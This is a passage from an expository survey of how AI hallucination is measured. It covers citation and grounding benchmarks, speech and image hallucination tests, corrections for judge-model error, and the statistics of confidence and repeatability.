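Opus's rate of 84% for research means that, for 84% of the sampled claims, the citation was wrong or the cited source didn't support the claim. Some of those claims are presumably true but badly sourced, so the figure isn't comparable with a rate of false statements, although bad sourcing is still a failure for a lawyer who has to file the citation. The average also mixes two units, claims and whole responses, so it is best to ignore it and use the separate rows.

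### What web search changes

Search helped enormously with research and medical questions. In legal cases it helped Opus but not GPT-5.2, and in coding it helped GPT-5.2 but not Opus. (The two small increases, of 2 and 3 points, could be chance.)

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. Since a claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check, subtracting the rate of bad citations from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

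| Research questions | Bad citation | Good citation, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of the bad citations for both models, since a model with search can copy a reference from a results page instead of writing it from memory. Search helped less with claims attached to a real source that doesn't support them (middle column). The share of these claims halved for Opus but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from citing sources that exist.

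*HalluHard* attributes this to titles appearing all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from the links they retrieved. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which a model can read directly. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from citing sources that are easier to read. A user who wanted the primary literature might prefer GPT's citations and then have to check about half of the claims.

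When a model uses search, the measurement also depends on whether the judge can open the same pages. Google's search service returned links that the judge could not open, so Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search. If they had kept it, the judge might have marked good citations as failures.

### Longer answers and later turns

Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims from each response reduces the advantage of saying little. This seems only partly right. Sampling five random claims from every answer, long or short, gives an estimate of each answer's share of bad claims and keeps long answers from dominating the average. But a model that made only five safe claims would still get an excellent rate, because the score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out.

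At the same hallucination rate, a longer answer contains more bad claims for the reader to find. With more reasoning on the legal questions, Opus 4.5 cited more distinct sources, up from 734 to 1,073, while its hallucination rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2%. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, although it was higher at medium effort than at low.

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose over the course of a conversation. The model's input for each reply includes the whole conversation so far, along with any mistakes in its earlier replies. If one of those replies wrongly described Anning as a fellow of the Geological Society, the model may build on the error when asked about her colleagues there. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later. This is direct evidence that errors carry over, but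 most incorrect references did not reappear, so repetition may not explain the whole rise. The follow-up questions may also be harder. In coding, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, apparently because requests narrow from "build this" to "fix this function", which gives the model fewer details to make up.

In a conversation, a repeated false citation can count as an error several times, so 1,500 sampled claims carry less information than 1,500 independent ones. The simulated user also responds to what each model has written, so two models that begin with the same question soon get different questions. First-turn error rates are therefore the fairest comparison between models, although later turns are closer to how people use the models.

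### Does the document entail the claim?

When the user supplies a document, checking a claim requires no search. The task becomes textual entailment, which language researchers studied long before chatbots. A text entails a claim if a person who read the text would conclude that the claim is true. Classifiers for textual entailment label each pair of text and claim as entailment, contradiction or neutral, which correspond to supported, contradicted and not found.

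Early entailment classifiers learned from pairs of single sentences and did badly on whole articles. Laban and colleagues (2022), in *SummaC*, got much better results by comparing sentences. For a document with sentences d₁, d₂, … and a summary with n sentences s₁, …, s_n, the simplest version of their score is

score = (1/n) · Σ_j max_i P(d_i entails s_j)

For each summary sentence, the program finds the document sentence that supports it best, then averages these support scores across the summary. This fails when the support is spread over two sentences. If the document reads "Anning sold ammonites to tourists. Each cost sixpence", neither sentence alone entails that Anning charged sixpence for an ammonite.

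*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) uses one model to write questions from the summary and another to answer them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. Different answers suggest an error. For "When did Anning find the plesiosaur?", the summary gives 1823 and the leaflet gives nothing. Each mismatch identifies a specific detail, so the result is easy to interpret. But the method misses errors in details that no question covers, and a badly worded question can produce a mismatch where the summary has no error.

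In MiniCheck (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett returned to direct comparison, using a small language model that they trained for the purpose. They used GPT-4 to generate training examples in which a claim depends on several facts in different sentences, because sentence-by-sentence comparison fails on such claims. The largest version has 770 million parameters and roughly matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but cost still matters to anyone who wants to check every answer a product gives.

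Specialized checkers have not clearly outperformed general ones since. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a benchmark with long supplied documents and careful human labels, and found that popular detectors still fell well short of the best achievable performance. A plain judge model with a simple prompt was competitive with them.

### FACTS Grounding

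Google's FACTS Grounding tests whether a long answer relies only on a supplied document. Each prompt in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) combines a request with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the instructions forbid outside knowledge. The second version, in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), keeps the prompts and replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

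The benchmark skips the splitting step. Each judge reads the complete answer and accepts it only if the document supports every claim that needs support. This avoids arguments about what counts as one claim, but it penalizes length heavily. If each claim has an independent probability e of being unsupported, an answer with n claims fails with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 2% and n = 20, a third of the answers fail.

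A whole-answer rule would reward brevity even more than FActScore does, so the judges also disqualify answers that don't address the request. In one example, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the reply is that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The reply may be entirely faithful to the report, but it counts as inaccurate. This remedy is simpler than F1@K and doesn't require anyone to choose a number of facts. It catches only flagrant evasion, though, since an answer that gives two of five reasons might well pass.

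Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of accepted answers, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (62.1%). GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, far below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but worse on supplied documents, which suggests that knowing more facts and sticking to a document are separate abilities.

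The percentages are less certain than their error margins of about two points suggest. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 answers, and their published precision and recall imply that people accepted 252 answers and rejected 68. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 bad answers but also rejected 69 good ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and rejected 42 good ones. Overall, GPT-5 accepted 64% of the answers and Gemini 77%, compared with 79% for people. Statistical methods can correct a rate for known judge errors, but the leaderboard only averages the two judges. Models from the judges' own families took the top four places, which may or may not be a coincidence.

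### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, has run a much-quoted summarization leaderboard since 2023. The original version had 1,000 articles, and the leading models' scores had become close. The current version, launched just after Gemini 3 Pro came out, has more than 7,700 unpublished articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sports to law. About half are technically dense. Models must summarize each article in at most a fifth of its length, without inferring anything or using their own knowledge.

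Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's summaries that fall below that threshold. The rate excludes refusals, but Vectara also publishes an answer rate and limited its launch ranking of the top 25 to models that answered at least 95% of the time. It also publishes the average summary length, but a model that copied one sentence from each article would presumably get a nearly perfect score. FACTS Grounding would disqualify many such replies.

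At launch, a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had the lowest error rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long and for technical articles. The leading reasoning models may have done worse than the small model because they draw more inferences and add more background, which the prompt forbids even when the additions are true. If so, the ranking matters mainly to users who want a summary to contain only what is in the source.

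The ranking also depends on a single detector, which Vectara sells. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's own researchers, Tamber, Bao and colleagues, cite the limitations of current detectors as their reason for building FaithJudge, a judge model that is given human-labeled examples of hallucinations before it grades a summary. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for selected models, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

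Gemini 3 Pro appears in three of these tests. When it answered without search, the judge in *HalluHard* faulted 84.1% of its sampled claims about research. In FACTS Grounding, 31.0% of its answers failed, and Vectara's HHEM flagged 13.6% of its summaries. *HalluHard* required the model to produce sources from memory, while the other two tests supplied the text. Even the 31.0% and the 13.6% measure different things, because FACTS Grounding counts evasive answers as failures and Vectara does not.

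## How are hallucinations measured in speech recognition, image description and image generation?

Transcripts and image captions can contain faithfulness errors, just as summaries can. Their source is audio or an image, so a checker can't simply compare sentences. Either someone has to write down what was said or shown, or the tester has to choose inputs for which the right answer is obvious. In image generation, the source is a written prompt and the output is a picture, which a person or another model has to inspect.

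### Why word error rate hides invented speech

In speech recognition the reference is the words that people actually spoke. The standard score is the word error rate. A program aligns the output with a human transcript of N words and counts the substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I) words:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate gives every word the same weight, regardless of its effect on meaning. *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from medical recordings. One model turned "I can not rotate my neck" into "I can rotate my neck", which is one deletion in six words, an error rate of 17%. The same model wrote "light headed" for "lightheaded" in a three-word sentence, which counts as a substitution and an insertion, an error rate of 67%. The harmless error therefore scores four times worse than the one that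 reverses the meaning of the sentence.

Averaging also makes invented text hard to detect. Suppose a test has 100 recordings of 15 words each, and a model adds an invented ten-word sentence to one of them. The model's word error rate rises by only 10/1,500, or about 0.7 percentage points.

Koudounas and colleagues therefore report four separate scores, for invented words, sound, grammar and meaning. The meaning score is 61 for the lost "not" and 9 for "light headed", where higher is worse. The score for invented words still ranks the two in the wrong order (3 and 23), because it also counts words. These scores cover more than hallucination in the strict sense of added content, since a dropped "not" adds nothing to the transcript.

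In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated language model, compare each machine transcript with the human one and label it as a hallucination, another kind of error, or correct. Their hallucination error rate is the share of recordings whose machine transcripts were labeled as hallucinations. Whisper large-v3, an open speech model from OpenAI, had almost the same word error rate on Supreme Court recordings (18.8%) as on medical conversations (19.2%), but its hallucination error rate was 15.4% on the court recordings and 4.5% on the medical ones.

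### Running the same recording twice

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the study that made the problem widely known, looked for invented text by running the same audio through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The audio consisted of 13,140 short segments from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. A program picked out segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the human transcript contained. In one segment, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". One run added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added one about egg wash.

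Manual review confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of these, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, an invented illness or a made-up web address. The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses may explain the difference, since 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group.

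The method misses any made-up phrase that Whisper produces identically in both runs, so 1.4% is probably too low. The researchers also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison was unfair to Whisper, because they had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed. Later studies found that other systems fail on different segments.

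### Recordings with no speech in them

Word error rate is undefined for clips without speech because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. But the correct transcript for these clips is empty, so any text the system produces is hallucinated, and testers don't need a human transcript to check it. The usual score is the share of these clips for which the system produces any text.

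In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) assembled 301,317 clips of animals, machines, noise and silence. Whisper large-v3 output words for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching", which the researchers trace to video subtitles in the training data. A comparison of two runs could miss stock phrases like these.

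The 40.3% figure depends on the length of the clips and on the test set. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the clips to fixed lengths, the rate was 52% at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 87% for the same model on a different set of speech-free clips. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Zolkepli found words in 62% of the model's outputs for room tone and 97% for music. Both figures rise to 100% if a lone full stop also counts as output.

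The choice of recordings matters even more when researchers search existing collections for failures. Zolkepli's search flagged 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which draws on podcasts and YouTube. GigaSpeech keeps only the parts of its recordings that contain speech, which excludes most of the places where Whisper invents text.

A recognizer that never wrote anything would score perfectly on silence, just as a chatbot that always declines to answer has a hallucination rate of zero. Zolkepli therefore also tests whether a model transcribes phrases that someone actually says. One version of Whisper, retrained for Malay on data that included speech-free audio, wrote words for only 9% of non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for large-v3. But it recovered 41% of the spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. Across five versions,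 those that wrote words for fewer non-speech sounds tended to delete more real speech.

This trade-off seems avoidable. Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent, synthesized recordings of a voice saying them, and trained models on these recordings and speech-free audio. The best model wrote words for 2% of the room-tone clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

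Newer recognizers also transcribe noise as words. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports hallucination rates between 25% and 36% on noise-only files for the Qwen, FunASR and Seed systems it compared with its own system.

### Inventions in real speech

Hallucinated words are easy to count when the audio is silent, but most users transcribe speech. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark any words in the machine transcripts that had no counterpart in the audio. Two people annotated each clip, and a third settled disagreements. All seven systems, three of them from Nvidia, hallucinated on between 21% and 44% of the clips. Users would see far lower rates, because the researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed most.

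The word error rates of transcripts with and without hallucinations overlapped heavily, and some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with an error rate as low as 6%. Language models were also poor at finding hallucinations. Given the correct transcripts for comparison, GPT-4o mini caught 63% of Whisper large-v3's hallucinations, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. It therefore flagged about twice as many transcripts as the annotators did. Atwany and colleagues used the same model as a judge, so the hallucination rates they reported may also be too high, although the *HALAS* clips are unusually hard.

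Some newer audio models answer questions about a recording instead of transcribing it. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tests ten of them on 12,000 pairs of a recording and an open-ended question. A judge model checks whether each answer has a basis in the audio. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a hallucination rate of 36.5%. Every model hallucinated most on music and least on speech.

### Objects that are not in the picture

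A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. The oldest widely used test of whether its descriptions match the picture is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed for the captioning systems of the time. It uses MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked every object of 80 types and written captions. A program finds the objects named in a new caption, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and checks them against the objects that the human labels and captions record:

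CHAIR_i = objects named but absent / all objects named

CHAIR_s = captions naming an absent object / all captions

One system described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The photograph has no bench, so the caption's CHAIR_i is 1/3 and its CHAIR_s is 1. A second system's caption left out the bench and had no errors, but it scored lower than the first on a standard captioning metric, which measures similarity to human captions. Captioning systems from 2018 named an absent object in 7% to 18% of their captions.

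CHAIR can't detect a wrong color or an invented object outside its 80 types, such as a hat. Its scores also depend on how much a model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked an early model, LLaVA, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average length rose from 64 to 91 words, and the share of outputs that mentioned an absent object rose from 33% to 63%. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions, so that a model can't score well by writing little.

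### Why a model that always says yes distorts a probe

Li and colleagues devised POPE as a test that wouldn't depend on the length of a model's description. The model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about absent ones. The absent objects are either chosen at random, common in the whole collection, or "adversarial", meaning that they often appear in other images with something that is in this one, as forks do with plates.

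The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). This is a strange choice for measuring hallucination, as some simple strategies show:

| Strategy | Accuracy | F1 | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
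| Right on two thirds of each kind | 67% | 67% | 33% |

A model that answers "yes" to every question hallucinates every absent object it is asked about, yet gets the same F1 as a model that uses the image and is right two times in three. In 2023, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question about common and adversarial objects and got an F1 of 66.7%, while LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time.

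The share of absent objects that a model says are present is a more direct measure, and one can calculate it from the published figures. For InstructBLIP, the best model that Li and colleagues tested, it was 16% for random objects and 45% for adversarial ones. *H-POPE* (2024) also found that models leaned toward "yes" when asked whether an object was present, but mostly toward "no" when asked about its attributes.

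Another remedy is to score questions in groups. According to *Mask What Matters* (2026), the hallucination part of the MME benchmark has two questions about each image and one score that requires both answers to be right. If one correct answer is "yes" and the other "no", a model that always answers "yes" gets zero. HallusionBench applies the same idea to 346 images, including illusions, and 1,129 questions to test whether a model relies on the picture or on what is usually true. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, got 31% of the question pairs right, while the other models in the original test all scored below 16%.

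### How much of the remaining error is in the labels

POPE takes its answers from the MSCOCO labels, which contain mistakes. *RePOPE* (2025) relabeled the pictures and found that the ranking of models changed noticeably. By late 2026 these mistakes could account for most of a good system's apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the picture and examines it further for others. Of the single-look answers, 234 were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 belonged to questions too ambiguous to keep, which leaves 56 real errors. The corrected accuracy on the single-look answers was 98%.

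Researchers still use both CHAIR and POPE, often to test remedies on old models. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports that its method brought LLaVA-1.5 to an average F1 of 87.7% on POPE, while 10% of the objects in its descriptions were still absent from the pictures. Such results can show that a remedy works, but they are weak evidence about the best current models because LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. The difference between the two figures also shows why a model needs both kinds of test, because a probe covers only objects the tester thought to ask about. AMBER, one of the benchmarks used in *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), combines free descriptions with probes.

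### Asking questions about a generated picture

When a model generates a picture from a prompt, the prompt is the reference. *TIFA* (2023) turns the prompt into multiple-choice questions with known answers. A second model answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the known ones.

Suppose the prompt is "two red apples beside a blue cup". The questions might ask what the fruit is, how many there are, what color they are, what is beside them, and what color that object is. A picture with three red apples beside a blue cup should score 4 out of 5. But mistakes by the answering model also change the image generator's score. It rises to 5 if that model miscounts the apples as two, and falls to 3 if that model counts correctly but identifies the cup as green.

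These mistakes don't simply average out. Let f be the share of details that the picture gets right, a the probability that the answering model gives the expected answer when the detail is right, and b the probability that it does so when the detail is wrong. The expected score is

a · f + b · (1 − f)

Suppose the answering model marks a fraction a = 0.95 of right details as right, and a fraction b = 0.25 of wrong ones. A generator that gets 90% of details right then scores 88%, and one that gets 80% right scores 81%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. The ranking stays the same as long as a and b are the same for both generators. They may differ, because an answering model that relies on what is typical could call a banana yellow even when the generator correctly drew the blue one in the prompt. For yes-or-no questions, a bias toward "yes" pushes b toward 1, so that even pictures with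 wrong details score as faithful.

The questions in *TIFA* also cover only what the prompt mentions. An unrequested dog beside the apples does not lower the score, although Koudounas and colleagues include unrequested elements in their description of hallucination in generated images. CHAIR, by contrast, counts additions and ignores omissions. Additions to a generated image are hard to score partly because a short prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified. The generator has to invent details such as a table and lighting, and a tester has to decide which of them are errors.

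The same approach can score generated video, but the questions must also cover changes over time, such as whether a cup stays blue throughout. If the answering model is given only a few frames, it may miss a change that happens between them.

### Comparing the settings

How an error can be detected depends largely on whether the reference is available when someone uses the system and whether the process linking the reference to the input is known.

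| Task | Reference | Available in use? | Link between reference and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Facts of the world | No | No known process |
| Summarizing a document | The document | Yes | They are the same |
| Speech recognition | The words spoken | No, only the recording | Known roughly |
| Image description | The objects in the scene | No, only the picture | Known roughly |
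| Image generation | The prompt | Yes | They are the same |
| Image reconstruction | The scanned object | No, only the measurement | Known, often precisely |

In summarization and image generation, the checker has the whole reference, and most of the remaining difficulty is judging whether the output matches it. In speech recognition, benchmark developers can pay people to write transcripts, but users don't have a transcript, and many detectors perform worse without one. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) found in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* that the best single detection method for Whisper was a classifier that uses the model's internal states and needs no transcript.

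When the process that produces a measurement is known precisely, as in medical or satellite imaging, a program can calculate what measurement a reconstructed image would have produced and compare it with the real one. Only a weaker version of this check is possible for speech, because the same sentence sounds different depending on the speaker and the room. In their study of speech-free audio, Barański and colleagues aligned suspicious phrases with the recording and looked for speech sounds that were improbable, too long or too short. This method can detect a sentence invented over silence, but it is less useful when the invented words sound like the real ones.

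## How far can a reported hallucination rate be trusted?

A published rate usually comes from a judge model that graded a limited number of answers once. The judge makes mistakes, a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different rate, and the model may answer the same question differently if asked again. The questions themselves can also be faulty. Testers can use standard statistics to estimate the error from the judge and from the choice of questions, but the other two sources of error are harder to quantify.

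### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 10% of a model's answers as hallucinated. People have checked its work before and found that it catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If h is the true hallucination rate, s the share of errors caught and f the share of good answers flagged, the flagged share r is

r = s · h + f · (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

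h = (r − f) / (s − f) = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 6.7%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are wrong. The judge catches 53 of them but also flags 47 correct answers, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and work out the direction of the bias. Missed errors lower the raw rate, and false alarms raise it. For this judge, the two effects cancel when the true rate is 20%. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

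False alarms therefore matter more as models improve. If a developer halves a model's true rate from 2% to 1%, the rate measured with this judge falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%, which most readers would take for a minor improvement.

### The labels that the correction needs

To estimate s and f, people have to label some answers that the judge has also graded. Bad answers are needed for s and good ones for f. Both estimates are uncertain, and Lee and colleagues carry that uncertainty through to the result. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

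[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − h)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of answers the judge graded, m₀ the number of good answers with human labels and m₁ the number of bad ones. With n = 1,000 and 100 labels of each kind, the example becomes 6.7% plus or minus about 6 points, which is almost useless. Most of the uncertainty comes from f, because there are so many good answers for the judge to flag by mistake. Additional labels should therefore go mainly to good answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

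The labels also take more work to collect than they might seem to. At a true rate of 6.7%, someone has to read about 1,500 randomly chosen answers to find 100 bad ones. Those 1,500 labels would give the rate to within about 1.3 points without a judge. So the correction saves work mainly when a labeled collection already exists or can be reused for many models.

Sharing labels between models is risky, though, because a judge may be better at grading one model than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is s − f and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.67 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.64 when grading Gemma 3 12B, both small models. On biology questions the figures were 0.53 and 0.18. Correcting both models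 with the same labels could then make the worse model appear better, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. The Gemma judge may have shared some of Gemma 3's mistakes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large, a judge from a different company, showed a similar gap (0.38 and 0.09).

A low J magnifies errors because the formula divides by it. Measured against the human ratings described earlier, GPT-5 had a J of only 0.40 as a judge in FACTS Grounding. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for every model before sharing labels. This seems right, although the checks use up part of the saving that made sharing attractive.

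### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines a few human labels with many machine labels on the same model's answers. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

λ · (judge's rate on unchecked answers) + (human rate on checked answers) − λ · (judge's rate on checked answers)

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets.

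Suppose the judge flags 10% of 10,000 answers that nobody has checked. People then check another 300, chosen at random, and find errors in 23 (7.7%), while the judge flags 33 of the same 300 (11%). With λ = 1, the estimate is 10% + 7.7% − 11% = 6.7%. The judge flagged a larger share of the checked sample than of the other answers, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more errors than usual, so the method lowers the human figure of 7.7%.

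For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. At λ = 0 it uses only the human labels, and with a well-chosen λ it is at least as precise as it would be with those labels alone. The gain in precision depends on the judge. For the judge in the example, the best λ is about 0.5, which makes the estimate from 300 human labels as precise as one from about 480 human labels alone. With λ = 1 there would be almost no gain. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) got considerably better estimates by dividing the data into groups and sampling from each (*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*).

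The checked answers have to be a random sample of the answers under test, so a new model needs new labels. For a single published rate, this method still seems safer than the other, because it doesn't assume that a judge behaves the same way with different models.

### MonperrusBench

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.93 for the best of five current judges, but the task was narrow. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the answers himself. The abstract gives the number of models as 29, but the full table lists 33. Thirteen models made no false statements about him, while Grok 4 made at least nine, including invented awards.

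He then gave each judge a biography and a list of the false facts he had found across all the models, and asked which of those facts appeared in the biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of the ones that did, and 99% of its matches were correct. GPT-5.2 found the same share, but about a third of its matches were wrong. GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.29.

The list makes the task much easier because the judge only has to recognize reworded versions of known falsehoods. Monperrus notes that it can't detect new ones. Gemini 3 Pro made four false statements when it wrote his biography, so it presumably could not have graded the other biographies from memory.

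An F1 score is also the wrong figure for correcting a rate, because it combines recall, which is s, with precision, the share of flags that are right, and precision depends on how common errors are. With s and f unchanged, the judge in the first example has a precision of 53% when 6.7% of answers are wrong and 94% when half of them are. Anyone who publishes a judge's accuracy should give s and f separately.

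### How many answers are enough?

A measured hallucination rate has sampling error even when the judge makes no mistakes. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, the standard error of the 5% rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.69 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. With 5 errors in 100 questions, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 9.3%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

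This assumes the items are independent, but claims from the same answer usually aren't. Suppose the 1,000 items are five claims from each of 200 answers, and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimated rate is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, so the 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 450 independent ones.

Comparisons between models can be more precise than each model's confidence interval suggests. Suppose one model makes 50 errors in 1,000 questions and another makes 60. If they answered different questions, the difference could easily be chance. But if they answered the same questions and both got 45 of them wrong, then the first model alone failed on 5 and the second alone on 15, which is fairly good evidence that the first is better. Few leaderboards publish the overlap in errors that readers need for this comparison.

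A test that finds no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is h, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ. The largest h that keeps this probability at 5% or more is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 answers without an error are compatible with a rate of up to 1%, and 1,000 with up to 0.3%. The thirteen models that wrote a clean biography of Monperrus each wrote only one, which by the exact formula rules out only failure rates above 95% for such biographies.

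### Asking the same question again

One model with a 5% error rate might always fail on the same 5% of questions, while another might have a 5% chance of failing on any question. Evaluators can't tell the two apart by asking each question once. If they ask each question four times, the first model gets all four answers right on 95% of the questions and the second on only about 81%. The first model's errors are easier to work around because users can learn which questions it gets wrong.

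Starting in February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how chatbот answers change over time. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing each article and again afterwards. Full Fact (2026) lists 39 major errors from the first five months. Some disappeared once the models could find the published fact check. In other cases a new error replaced the old one. For example, Grok's first answer included a made-up quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Its later answer corrected the quotation but wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

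The 39 errors can't be turned into a rate because the article doesn't give the number of questions, and it lists an error once even if four models made it. Google objected that the models were out of date and that Full Fact had used a developer interface (API) instead of the public website. OpenAI also objected to the use of the API, and added that some prompts contained links to posts instead of the images themselves. These are fair reasons not to treat the errors as typical of what the public sees. Google also said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. This reply is weaker because the fact checks were online by then.

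Full Fact has since begun testing models more systematically. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a planned series, it asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. It annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The common failures were presenting outdated information as current and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. There were few clear failures of consistency, but in one case a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

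Twenty-two questions are too few to rank models, even if each is asked many times. Repetition shows how stable the answers to those questions are, but little about how models would answer other questions. The daily design also doesn't separate chance from real change, because a developer may have updated the model overnight or a search may have returned a different page. The distinction hardly matters to a user, but a developer trying to fix the problem needs to know the cause. The ODI, a British data institute, also found high variance when it tested 11 models on questions about UK public information.

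Google DeepMind released a much larger test of repeatability in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four closely related variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In the main score, a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

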